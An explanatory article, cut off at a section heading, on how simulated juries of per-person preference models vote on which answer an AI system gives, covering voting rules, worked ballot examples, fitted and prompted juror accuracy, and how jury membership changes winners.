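# How Jury Membership and Voting Rules Change the Outputs a Simulated Jury Selects

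## How a simulated jury chooses an output

A simulated jury is a set of models that vote on what an AI system should output, with each model predicting one person's preferences. Each person first compares examples, and a developer fits a model to those comparisons. The models then vote in place of the people on each later decision. When the models disagree, changing whose models are on the jury or how their votes are combined can change which output wins.

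The standard way of training a language model on human feedback pools people's preferences instead of holding such a vote. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a single reward model learns from all the comparisons to score how much people would like an answer. Where annotators disagree, the model still produces one score, and nobody can tell from it who preferred what. Freedman (2026) argues in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that pooling also combines preferences, but implicitly, and that a system serving people with different values should combine their preferences openly, so that others can audit and dispute the result.

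### From slate to winner

A language model first writes a slate, the set of candidate outputs that the jury votes on. In Freedman's experiments, a model wrote thirty candidate answers to three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. She prompted it for answers that differ in the moral concerns they uphold or reject. This variety matters because a jury that faces ten versions of one answer has almost nothing to decide. The jury can only choose from the slate, even if a better answer is possible.

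Next, each juror model scores every candidate as the person it simulates would, then ranks the candidates by score to produce its ballot. In Freedman's set-up, a juror consists of six weights, one for each moral concern (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity). Each candidate has a rating between −2 and 2 on each concern for how far it upholds or offends it. The juror's score for a candidate is the sum of each weight times the corresponding rating.

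The question of whether the law should punish blasphemy, which she used to fit the jurors but not in the vote, illustrates the arithmetic. One answer, that blasphemy is a poison the magistrate must cut out, is rated −1 on care, +1 on proportionality, +1 on authority and +2 on purity. Her simulated sixteenth-century traditionalists have average weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2 on those four concerns, so a juror with those weights scores the answer −0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.9. The same juror gives 3.3 to an answer that would punish blasphemy but keep the penalty in proportion, and −1.7 to one that rejects punishment because words wound nobody. A juror with the average weights of her twenty-first-century progressives scores the three answers −2.6, 1.1 and 3.0, so this juror's ballot ranks them in the opposite order.

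Sorting the answers into a ballot keeps their order but discards how strongly a juror prefers one to another. The traditionalist, for example, is close to indifferent between the top two answers and strongly against the last, but the ballot doesn't show this. Freedman points out that multiplying all of a juror's weights by the same positive number leaves the ballot unchanged, so a vehement juror and a lukewarm one with the same leanings count equally. This can be seen as a loss, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* gives two reasons to accept it. Adding up strengths of feeling assumes that one person's can be compared with another's, and it may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option.

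The ballots together make up the preference profile. A voting rule, also called a social choice function, takes any profile and returns a winner from the slate. If juror *n* has the ranking ≻ₙ over the slate *A*, the profile of an *N*-seat jury is σ = (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ, …, ≻_N), and the rule is a function *f* with *f*(σ) in *A*. Since the profile is the rule's only input, jurors can affect the decision only through their ballots.

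### Where the idea comes from

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system on a suggestion by Conitzer and others that models of people's moral values might vote. The system chooses what an autonomous vehicle with failed brakes should do when every remaining option will hurt someone. They trained it on 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, applied the scheme to choosing which charity should receive a donation of food that is about to expire. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of the nonprofit 412 Food Rescue each got a model. The models rank the possible recipients of every donation, and a human dispatcher chooses from the top twelve. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, modelled the individual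 annotators behind a dataset to decide whether an online comment is toxic, though their jurors predict labels rather than rank options. The Habermas Machine, the subject of *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), picks a statement of common ground for a group of people who disagree about a political question. Freedman's jury picks which answer a language model gives.

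The computer scientist Procaccia (2026) teaches the general scheme under the name "virtual democracy" in *Social Choice and AI*. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that when an AI system is assembled from many people's models, the contributors could govern it by a WeBuildAI-style vote. The paper's own systems had no such governance and were centrally controlled.

### Counting thirty ballots

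An invented jury of 30 seats, the size that Freedman also used, is enough to show what the voting rule does. Suppose that the slate holds a traditional answer T, a progressive answer P and a compromise C, and that the juror models return these ballots:

| Seats | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | T | C | P |
| 11 | P | C | T |
| 6 | C | P | T |

Under *plurality*, the candidate with the most first choices wins. T has 13, P has 11 and C has 6, so T wins.

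*Instant runoff* (IRV) also begins with first choices, but it removes the candidate with the fewest, passes that candidate's ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one candidate is left. (The textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls it "single transferable vote" and stops the count once a candidate has a majority, which produces the same winner.) Here C drops out, its six ballots go to P, and P defeats T by 17 to 13.

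The *Borda count* uses the full ranking on each ballot. With *m* candidates, a ballot gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0, and the candidate with the highest total wins. With three candidates, the points are 2, 1 and 0. T gets 13 × 2 = 26 points. P gets 11 × 2 from its own supporters and 6 × 1 from C's, for a total of 28. C gets 6 × 2 from its supporters and one point from each of the other 24 jurors, for a total of 36. C therefore wins under Borda, although IRV eliminated it in the first round.

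*Copeland's method* compares the candidates in pairs. The candidate that more jurors rank above the other wins the pair, and the candidate that wins the most pairs wins the vote. C beats T by 17 to 13, because everyone outside T's own camp prefers C. C also beats P by 19 to 11, and P beats T by 17 to 13. C wins the vote with two wins, against one for P and none for T. C is also a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other candidate head to head. The term is named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied such contests.

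A Condorcet winner does not always exist. Suppose that ten jurors rank T, C, P, another ten rank C, P, T, and the last ten rank P, T, C. Then T beats C, C beats P, and P beats T, each by 20 to 10, and Copeland's method ends in a three-way tie. The *Schulze method*, which the Habermas Machine can use, addresses such circles by following chains of head-to-head wins from one candidate to another. Each chain is as strong as its narrowest win, and candidate X finishes ahead of candidate Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. In a circle of three with unequal majorities, this has the same effect as ignoring the narrowest majority. The majorities in the circle above are equal, so Schulze also leaves a tie there. Where a Condorcet winner exists, Schulze elects it, and in the earlier 30-seat example it elects C.

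So the same profile produces three different winners, depending on the voting rule. T is the favourite of the largest group, but 17 of the 30 jurors rank it last and it loses both of its head-to-head contests, which makes it the hardest to defend as the choice of the jury as a whole. A majority prefers P to T, but 19 jurors prefer C to P, and P faced T alone only because C had too few first choices to survive the opening round. C beats each rival head-to-head and no juror ranks it last, but only six jurors rank it first. Whether C should win depends on whether a vote is meant to find the answer most people can live with or to give the larger camps their way.

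More counting cannot settle that dispute. *Aggregation* describes the choice of method as itself a value judgement, and Freedman notes that, by known impossibility results, no single rule satisfies every property one might want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* observes that profiles on which the methods disagree, as they do in this example, are not hard to find. Such disagreement requires some division among the jurors. If 16 or more of the 30 had the same first choice, plurality, IRV, Copeland and Schulze would all elect it, and only Borda could still choose a different output.

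The voting rule also has to receive each juror's ballot separately. Noothigattu and colleagues instead merged the individual models into one summary model of society before the vote. In their summary, each option has a typical utility with random variation of the same size around it, and the resulting spread of rankings serves as the profile. They proved that plurality, Borda, Copeland and several other common rules all accept the option with the highest typical utility as a winner for such a profile. The operator therefore doesn't have to choose a rule, which they reasonably present as an advantage. However, the summary assumes that people's rankings scatter around one shared order, and the rankings of two opposed camps do not. It could never produce the 30-seat profile, because the rules disagree on that profile.

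### Other jurors, or another count

Replacing jurors and counting the same jurors' ballots differently are separate changes, and each may affect which output wins. The 30-seat example has so far covered only the change in counting.

If two of the 13 jurors who favour T in this 30-member jury are replaced with two who vote like the 11 who favour P, P leads by 13 first choices to 11, and plurality elects P instead of T. The same replacement doesn't change the winner under the other rules. IRV still elects P, now by 19 to 11. Borda still elects C, with 36 points to 32 for P, and C still wins both of its head-to-head contests, beating P by 17 to 13 and T by 19 to 11. The effect of changing jurors therefore depends on the voting rule, and an experiment that varies the jury under a single rule measures that effect only for that rule.

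Freedman lists the slate as another control an operator can adjust. If the operator removes C, only two candidates remain, and P wins 17 to 13 under all five rules. An operator who wanted P could therefore get it without changing the jury or the rule. Comparisons of juries or rules must keep the slate fixed, because otherwise one cannot tell which change affected the winner.

### Disagreement about values and error about facts

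The word "jury" suggests a group that tries to establish a fact. A criminal jury has to decide whether the defendant committed the crime, and the correct answer does not depend on what the jurors think. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is a famous argument for using large juries to answer such questions. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each juror picks the correct one with probability *p* above one half, and that the jurors err independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. For three jurors, the probability of a correct majority is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time with three jurors and about 85 percent with 25.

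AI developers use panels of language models to judge whether an answer is correct, but the assumption that the models' votes are independent is weak. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes and did little or no better than its best member. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model panels got 89.61 percent of its judgements right, against 89.55 percent for the best single model, because the strongest models share most of their mistakes. Voting helped somewhat more in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), where three classifiers that sort speakers at city council meetings were right between 84.7 and 86.7 percent of the time separately and 87.7 percent by majority vote, even though all three ran on the same underlying model.

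These percentages are meaningful only because the panels could be checked against a correct answer. The 30-seat example has no correct answer. The 13 jurors who rank T first disagree with the 11 because they want a different answer, not because they misread the evidence. Enlarging the jury doesn't resolve the disagreement. If every group were a hundred times larger, with 1,300 jurors ranking T first, plurality would still elect T, IRV would still elect P, and the other rules would still elect C. A larger sample only measures more precisely how the population is divided.

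On a fact-finding panel, two models that always vote alike are a defect because the second adds no information. But two jurors who always vote alike on a jury about values may simply represent two people who think alike, and removing one would take away someone's vote. Methods for improving fact-finding panels, such as dropping judges whose votes overlap with those of others, can therefore do harm when applied to juries about values.

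Researchers differ on how much of the disagreement in practice is about values. Gordon and colleagues report that in one toxicity dataset, more than a third of annotators, on average, disagree with any judgement that a comment is toxic, even after a correction for careless labelling. Clearer instructions might remove some of this disagreement. They argue that much of it is probably irreducible because people dispute where harassment begins, so a classifier's labels will match some people's views and contradict others'. Conitzer and others, whom Noothigattu and colleagues quote with approval, hope instead that a vote among many people's moral views will cancel out each person's particular mistakes. This applies the jury theorem's reasoning to ethics, and it assumes that moral views can be mistaken in the way that guesses can. That assumption is plausible for someone who judged in haste and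 would answer differently on reflection, but it looks much weaker for the traditionalists and progressives in the blasphemy example, who would go on disagreeing however carefully each of them thought.

Even when a simulated jury votes on a question of values, whether each juror model votes as the person it simulates would have voted is a question of fact. If the votes don't match, carefully choosing thirty jurors and a voting rule is of little use.

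## How juror models are built and how their errors reach the vote

A developer can build a juror model by fitting a scoring model to a person's choices between pairs of answers, or by giving a language model a description of the person and asking it to vote as that person would. Both methods produce some ballots that the person would not have cast. Whether those ballots change the winner depends heavily on whether the errors favor different answers or all favor the same one.

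### Fitting a model to a person's choices

Most fitted jurors rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability. If a person's scores for answers *i* and *j* are rᵢ and rⱼ, the person picks *i* with probability

P(*i* ≻ *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

If two answers have equal scores, a juror picks each one 50 percent of the time. In the blasphemy example, the average sixteenth-century traditionalist scored the harshest answer 3.9 and the answer that keeps the penalty in proportion 3.3. With a gap of 0.6, such a person would pick the harshest answer about 65 percent of the time. The answer that rejects punishment scored −1.7, which is 5.6 below the harshest answer, so the same person would pick the harshest answer over it more than 99 percent of the time. Fitting works in the opposite direction, because the developer sees the choices and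 searches for the scores that make them most probable.

Doing this from scratch for each person would take too much data, typically thousands of comparisons. Low-rank reward modelling gets around the problem by assuming that people's preferences differ along a small number of shared dimensions. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use comparisons from many people at once to learn a set of *K* basis functions, *V*, each of which scores an answer in a different respect. A person is then a list of *K* weights, *w*, and that person's reward for an answer *a* is

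R(*a*) = *wV*(*a*) = w₁v₁(*a*) + … + w_K v_K(*a*).

The six moral concerns in Freedman's experiments serve as *V*, except that she specified them in advance. Learned basis functions have no labels, and the data don't determine them uniquely. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that transforming the basis functions and applying the reverse transformation to everyone's weights leaves every score unchanged. A weight of 0.8 on the third learned function therefore doesn't mean that the person cares about any particular thing.

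To add a new juror, the developer keeps *V* fixed and estimates only *w*. Bose and colleagues represent each answer by 4,096 numbers, so a linear reward model built directly on that representation would need 4,096 weights per person, whereas theirs needs only *K*, a much smaller number. Fixing *V* also makes the fitting easier, because it leaves an ordinary logistic regression. Learning *V* and the weights together is unstable because each depends on the other, and the search can get stuck in many poor solutions.

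Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons further by having their system ask, after each reply, about the pair of responses for which its prediction of the person's choice is most uncertain. They report that 10 to 20 replies are enough to estimate the weights. In a test with real users, responses tailored in this way beat GPT-4o's default responses 67 percent of the time. This is evidence that the weights capture some of a person's real preferences, but the test didn't measure how well the weights would rank a whole slate.

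A small number of comparisons is enough only if *V* covers what the newcomer cares about. If nobody in the original data gave much weight to religious duty, there may be no set of weights that reproduces a devout person's rankings, and asking that person more questions won't help. Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so the model can't represent someone who opposes a dimension that other people value unless *V* also contains its opposite. Freedman drops this requirement, which lets her simulated sixteenth-century traditionalists have an average weight of −1.0 on equality.

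Because of the form of the reward, the overall size of a juror's weights doesn't affect the ballot. For any *c* > 0, *cwV*(*a*) is greater than *cwV*(*b*) exactly when *wV*(*a*) is greater than *wV*(*b*), so every pair of answers keeps its order. The ballot therefore depends only on the direction of *w*, which is *w*/‖*w*‖. The length of *w* matters during fitting because it determines how consistently the model predicts the person will choose. Doubling the traditionalist's weights widens the gap between the top two answers from 0.6 to 1.2 and raises the predicted chance of picking the harshest from 65 to 77 percent. Someone who answers the questions half-attentively may therefore get smaller weights than a careful person with the same leanings.

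An error in direction, unlike one in length, can change the ballot. Suppose the fitted weight on care for this traditionalist is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The harshest answer now scores 3.5 and the proportionate one 3.7, so they trade places, while the answer that rejects punishment stays last at −1.3. Small errors like this one swap answers that the person rated almost equally. The person may hardly mind, but if those two answers are also the jury's front-runners, the swap affects the vote as much as any other would.

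### Prompting a model to vote as someone else

A developer can build a prompted juror without any comparisons, either by describing the person's demographic group or by supplying things the person has said. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that uses what the person has said. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes an opinion and ranks candidate statements on the user's behalf, often when the user isn't present. The platform then combines the rankings using the Schulze method.

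The demographic version is cheaper, but there is good reason to distrust it. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested it by prompting four models, including GPT-4, in the summer of 2023 to answer as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They compared the models' answers with those of 3,200 human participants. Members of each group answered for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. If the prompts worked, the models' answers should have resembled the members' own.

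The models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to group members' own answers. On a question about what life is like for the group, the researchers used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, making 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 16 of the 24 for non-binary people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 23 for White people. On questions where identity is relevant but doesn't settle the answer, such as immigration policy, the figures were 32 of 48 for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message is toxic, though identity made little difference to those answers anyway.

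Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, where passages that name a group are often written by people outside it. When asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border, which is presumably not how most visually impaired people think about the issue.

They found a second bias, which they call flattening. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, so its answers for a group cluster around those of a typical member. This shrinks differences within the group, such as those between Black women and White women. If ten people with the same demographic label would have split six to four, ten juror models prompted with that label may all vote with the six, leaving the minority view with no votes.

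Replacing a group's label with names common in that group reduced the first bias, and raising the randomness of the model's output reduced the second, but neither bias disappeared. Extra randomness is a doubtful remedy for a jury, since random variation between ballots need not match real disagreements among the group's members.

The models in that study are now three years old. Wang and colleagues expected newer models trained in the same way to have the same biases, but made no claim about models trained by other methods. More recent evidence from Low and colleagues points in a similar direction, even though their agents work from individual notes rather than group labels. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the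 topic. Opinions from agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, were about as similar, at 0.747. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

The opinions are probably alike because the model falls back on its own default view of the topic where the notes don't cover it, an explanation Low and colleagues also favour. The users might simply agree, but it is hard to believe that 36 people would have started their statements identically. Agents with longer profiles of their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15). Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. Even so, a developer who wants a prompted juror to vote like the person it represents should probably ask that person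 about the issue at hand before collecting more general background.

### How accurate fitted jurors are

The usual measure of a fitted juror model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it orders correctly. Freedman fitted a model of each simulated juror from 20 comparisons, then checked the model's ordering against the juror's true weights. The models ordered 91 percent of pairs correctly for the sixteenth-century cohort, 86 percent for the twentieth and 90 percent for the twenty-first.

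Bose and colleagues tested their method on simulated and real people whose choices had not been used to learn *V*. The real people included participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that the models in the food-donation system at 412 Food Rescue predict about 90 percent of comparisons correctly.

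| Whose preferences | Comparisons per person | Juror models | Pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated historical jurors | 20 | 86–91% | – |
| Simulated chatbot users | 9 | 93–96% | 86–93% |
| Real raters of Reddit summaries | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Real PRISM participants | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Real 412 Food Rescue stakeholders | about 100 | about 90% | – |

Juror models are much less accurate for real people judging open-ended text than for simulated people. The simulations are a favourable case because the simulated people choose by a weighted sum of a few scores, exactly as the juror model assumes. Freedman's models also had the correct basis functions. The food-donation models predicted real people, but on a narrow question where seven facts about each recipient organisation represented everything a voter might consider. An answer about marriage is harder to reduce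 to seven facts.

On PRISM, individual modelling beat a single pooled model by ten percentage points, using only about four comparisons per person. The gain varied with the method and the dataset. Two rival methods of individual modelling that Bose and colleagues tested on the same newcomers scored 59.0 and 58.2 percent, worse than the pooled model. On the Reddit summaries, individual modelling beat pooling by only 2.4 points.

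The figures for real people may also understate how well the models capture preferences. They measure how often a model matches a choice someone made once, and people don't always choose consistently. The traditionalist whose scores for two answers differ by 0.6 would pick the lower-scoring one 35 percent of the time, so even a perfect model of that person would match only about 65 percent of such choices. Freedman's measure has no such ceiling because it compares two orderings directly. The share of pairs that are out of order on a juror's ballot is unknown, and the 71 percent on PRISM doesn't imply that it is 29 percent.

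Even at Freedman's accuracy of 86 percent, few ballots on a long slate will be entirely right. A slate of ten answers contains 45 pairs, and a juror model would order about six of them incorrectly.

### From wrong ballots to a different winner

In the 30-seat example, 13 jurors rank T, C, P, 11 rank P, C, T, and 6 rank C, P, T. Suppose each juror model has a one-in-five chance of swapping its person's first and second choices, independently of the others. On average, six of the 30 ballots then have one pair in the wrong order, so the models order 84 of the 90 pairs across all ballots correctly, or 93 percent.

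Borda, Copeland and Schulze still elect C more than 99% of the time. C is the second choice on 24 ballots, so most of the swaps help it. The plurality result is far less stable, because T led P by only two first choices, and with these errors T finishes ahead of P only about half the time.

A larger jury makes the plurality result more stable because chance errors in opposite directions offset each other more fully. With 3,000 jurors in the same proportions, T finishes ahead of P about 96 percent of the time. But errors still reduce T's average lead over P from 200 first choices to 40, since T has the most supporters to lose and P gains some of C's. Independent errors can therefore favour one candidate over another, and a larger jury doesn't correct this.

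Suppose the models make the same number of mistakes, but all six are about supporters of C. This could happen if the developer prompted these jurors with a label that led the model to portray them as outsiders see them, as P supporters with reservations. All six ballots then rank P, C, T. Accuracy is still 93 percent, but the jury now has 17 jurors who rank P, C, T and 13 who rank T, C, P, so P wins under all five rules. An operator could have got the same result by replacing the six supporters of C with six more supporters of P. Enlarging the jury to 3,000 would not help, because the same error would produce 600 wrong ballots.

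Overall accuracy cannot distinguish these two cases. A developer would have to measure accuracy separately for each group, as Freedman does for her cohorts, and check which candidates the errors favour. Alternatively, a developer could test the outcome. Low and colleagues cite earlier work by Jarrett and others that counts an agent as a faithful representative if the group reaches the same decision it would have reached with the person present. By that standard, most of the scattered swaps under Borda are harmless. The six shared swaps would show up only if someone replaced all six models at once with the people they represent, because correcting any single ballot still leaves P the winner with 16 first choices.

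Fitted jurors can also share errors, because they all score answers with the same *V*. If *V* rates the proportionate answer on blasphemy one point too high on care, the answer's score rises for nearly every juror, because all of Freedman's cohorts give care a positive average weight. The score rises by 0.5 for the average sixteenth-century traditionalist and by 1.2 for the average twenty-first-century progressive. Collecting more comparisons from each juror would not reliably remove the error, because it is in *V*'s rating of the answer rather than in the jurors' estimated weights.

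### Which voting rules withstand noisy ballots

Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted ballots as on the true ones. They assume each person *i* has a true ranking σᵢ*, and the predicted ballot σᵢ is a random distortion of it. They use the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ballot is proportional to φᵈ, where *d* is the number of pairs that the ballot orders differently from the true ranking and φ is between 0 and 1. When φ is near 0, the predicted ballot almost always matches the true ranking, and when φ = 1, every ranking is equally likely.

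Statisticians usually apply the Mallows model to people who are all trying to guess the same correct ranking. Kahng and colleagues instead give each person their own true ranking, so the noise represents mistakes by the juror models, not disagreement among the jurors. Under the Mallows model, two candidates are less likely to be swapped the further apart they are in the true ranking. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, adjacent candidates appear in the correct order on 67 percent of ballots, and the person's first and last choices do on 76 percent.

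Their positive result is for the Borda count. If one candidate's average Borda score on the true ballots is far enough above another's, the probability that the predicted ballots reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the jury grows. More exactly, let β > ½ be the models' accuracy on pairs that lie κ positions apart, counting inclusively. For any ε > 0 there is a constant, depending only on β and ε, such that if the average scores differ by at least 2*s*, and *s* is at least that constant times κ log κ, then a jury of *n* keeps the two candidates in order with probability at least 1 − εⁿ. Intuitively, a mistaken ballot usually moves a candidate by only a few places, each worth one point, and these small gains and losses average out over many ballots.

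With 30 jurors and φ = 0.5, the bound used in the proof guarantees nothing until two answers' Borda scores differ by about 13 points per ballot, but on a slate of ten they can differ by at most nine. For juries of the size that Freedman used, the support for Borda therefore comes less from the theorem than from simulations. Kahng and colleagues ran these with 100 voters and 40 candidates, including cases where the voters split between two exactly opposite rankings, and the chance of reversing a pair fell quickly as the Borda gap grew. They simulated only Borda, so the results don't show how much worse another rule would have done.

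Their negative result covers every rule, including Copeland and Schulze, that follows the head-to-head majorities whenever those form a consistent order. They prove that for any φ strictly between 0 and 1, with enough voters, some profiles have a large majority in every head-to-head comparison, yet the noise almost certainly changes the order.

The construction in Kahng and colleagues' appendix can be illustrated with three candidates and φ = 0.5. Suppose that 5,000 jurors rank X, Y, Z and 4,000 rank Y, Z, X. X beats both Y and Z by 5,000 to 4,000, so Copeland and Schulze elect X. The first group ranks Y directly below X, so noise puts Y above X on a third of its ballots. The second group ranks X two places below Y, so noise puts X above Y on only about 24 percent of its ballots. On average, only about 4,286 of the 9,000 noisy ballots rank X above Y, and both rules elect Y. No juror model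 is biased against X. The errors favour Y because noise is more likely to reverse two candidates ranked next to each other than two ranked further apart.

This shows that such rules can fail badly, but not that they usually do. In the 30-seat example, Copeland and Schulze were about as robust to independent swaps as Borda.

Kahng and colleagues judge each voting rule by whether noisy ballots give the same winner as the true ballots under that rule. Borda passes this test in the nine-thousand-seat example, where Y beats X by 13,000 points to 10,000 on the true ballots and still wins with the noise. But most jurors prefer X to either rival, and anyone who thinks X should win for that reason will say Borda picks the wrong winner both times. Borda's stability is a reason to choose it only if its winner on perfect ballots is acceptable. The 412 Food Rescue system uses Borda partly because of these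 stability results.

Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectures a broader advantage for Borda. Among fair rules that give each voter little influence and never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, he expects Borda to preserve outcomes best when random errors corrupt the votes. The last condition excludes plurality, which elects T in the 30-seat example although T loses to both rivals. So far Heilman has derived this only for three candidates and for corrupted votes almost unrelated to the originals, a level of error too high for any juror model that should be in use.

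All of this work on noise assumes that the errors are random. Kahng and colleagues also assume that each model errs independently and equally often, and that a person's true ranking is the likeliest ballot. Prompted jurors that share a model's default opinion do not err independently. When the model systematically misrepresents a group, its members' true rankings are also no longer the likeliest ballots. Borda offers no special protection against such errors. When the models misrepresented the six supporters of C in the same way, the winner changed from C to P under Borda, Copeland and Schulze.

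## Who sits on the jury

An operator with a pool of juror models must decide which of them vote. The operator can allocate seats by group, for instance six to women and six to men, which sets each group's weight directly. Another option is to draw jurors at random, with the same chance for every model in the pool. A stratified draw combines the two methods. The operator divides the pool into groups, gives each group seats in proportion to its share of some population, and draws at random within each group.

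An operator can use allocation to give extra seats to the people a decision affects most, but can also use it to get a preferred result. A random draw avoids deliberate favouritism but reproduces any imbalance in the pool. If most of the people who volunteered to have their preferences modelled are young, most of the jurors will be young too. Stratifying by age corrects this, but an operator can stratify only by recorded attributes. Freedman allocated ten of the 30 seats in her mixed jury to each of three centuries and drew jurors at random within each century.

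### Seats by group

The practitioner who deploys Gordon and colleagues' toxicity classifier fills 12 jury seats by writing a "juror sheet" for each. A sheet can specify one characteristic, such as being Black, or several, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman. In the demonstration, the potential jurors were the 17,280 annotators who rated the 107,620 comments in the training data from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The annotators also gave their race, gender, political affiliation and other attributes. A model trained on the text of the comments, the annotators' groups and each annotator's ratings predicts how any annotator would rate a new comment.

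To reach a verdict, the system draws 12 annotators who match the juror sheets, averages their predicted ratings, and repeats this with new draws to form 100 juries. It takes the median of the 100 averages, a method called median-of-means, and classifies the comment as toxic if that median is 1 or more. Taking the median prevents a few unusual draws or badly modelled jurors from deciding the outcome, but it offers little protection if the model is wrong about most jurors. The system also shows how the juries split, so if 85 find a comment toxic and 15 don't, the practitioner can see that the verdict depended partly on which members of each group were drawn.

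Averaging preserves how strongly jurors feel, which ranked ballots discard. If eight jurors rate a comment's toxicity 0 and four rate it 4, the average is 1.33 and the jury finds the comment toxic, although two-thirds of the jurors see nothing wrong with it. The system can also take a majority vote on yes-or-no labels, in which case the same jury would clear the comment.

Eighteen moderators of online communities tried designing juries for a hypothetical platform, and Gordon and colleagues could analyse 16 of the results. Of the annotators who labelled the training data, 74 percent were White. The share of non-White jurors on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times their share among those annotators, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.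 On average, their juries reversed 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. Reversals were more common on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about comments whose classification changed and 37.2 percent of the time about the others.

The 13.6 percent does not isolate the effect of choosing jurors, because moving from the standard classifier to a moderator's jury also changed the method of prediction. The standard classifier has no jurors and predicts one label per comment. The method makes a difference by itself. For groups of ten annotators who were not specially selected, the jury model's predicted average rating was off by 0.27 points and the standard classifier's by 0.41. A better baseline would have been a simulated jury with the same make-up as the training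 data. Freedman's later experiments compare juries built from the same kind of juror model, and membership often changes the winner there too.

A practitioner can also vary the jury with the comment, for example by keeping six permanent jurors and choosing six others by topic. This gives more say to people with relevant experience. But someone must decide which group each comment concerns, and a program that misidentifies the topic will choose the wrong jurors.

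Finally, the system can search for a counterfactual jury, the most similar jury that would have reached the opposite verdict. If group *k* has *p*ₖ seats on the actual jury and *p*ₖ* on the alternative, the search minimises Σ(*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ*)² while keeping the total at 12 and reversing the verdict. Squaring the differences favours juries whose changes are spread over several groups. Moving two seats from one group to another adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the sum, whereas moving one seat between each of two separate pairs of groups adds only 4. For a jury that ranks candidates, counting the seats that would have to move to another group is simpler.

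### How many seats must change hands

In the 30-seat example, 13 jurors rank T, C, P, 11 rank P, C, T, and 6 rank C, P, T. Suppose that an operator can replace jurors only with others who cast one of these three ballots, and that a tie does not count as a change of winner. The smallest changes that produce a new winner are:

| Voting rule | Winner | Seats replaced | Smallest change | New result |
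|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | T | 2 | T supporters replaced by P supporters | P leads T by 13 to 11 |
| IRV | P | 3 | P supporters replaced by T supporters | T beats P by 16 to 14 |
| Copeland | C | 3 | P supporters replaced by T supporters | T beats both rivals by 16 to 14 |
| Borda | C | 4 | C supporters replaced by T supporters | T has 34 points, C 32 and P 24 |

Under plurality, replacing one supporter of T with a supporter of P only ties the two at 12 votes each, so the operator has to replace two. Replacing supporters of C instead takes three seats, because P gains votes but T doesn't lose any.

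Under IRV, replacing two jurors can turn P's 17 to 13 final-round win over T into a 15 to 15 tie, and replacing a third can put T ahead. The operator could instead replace three of P's supporters with supporters of C. P would then have eight first choices to C's nine and drop out first, and C would beat T 17 to 13.

Under Copeland, T again has to overturn C's 17 to 13 lead, which requires replacing three jurors. P trails C 11 to 19 and would need five replacements. The Schulze method also requires three, since two would leave T and C tied.

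Borda is the most resistant rule. Replacing a supporter of C with a supporter of T adds two points to T and takes one from C, so three replacements reduce C's lead over T from ten points to one. By then, 16 of the 30 jurors rank T first, but C still wins by 33 points to 32. T wins after the fourth replacement. P would need five replacements to win, because no permitted replacement cuts C's eight-point lead over P by more than two points.

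In election research, the *margin of victory* is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner. The changed ballots can normally contain any ranking, which lowers Borda's margin in the example to three. Replacing three supporters of C with jurors who rank T first, P second and C last gives T 32 points, C 30 and P 28. The other three margins stay the same. Part of Borda's extra stability in the table therefore comes from the assumption that nobody in the pool ranks C last.

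### When the changes are random

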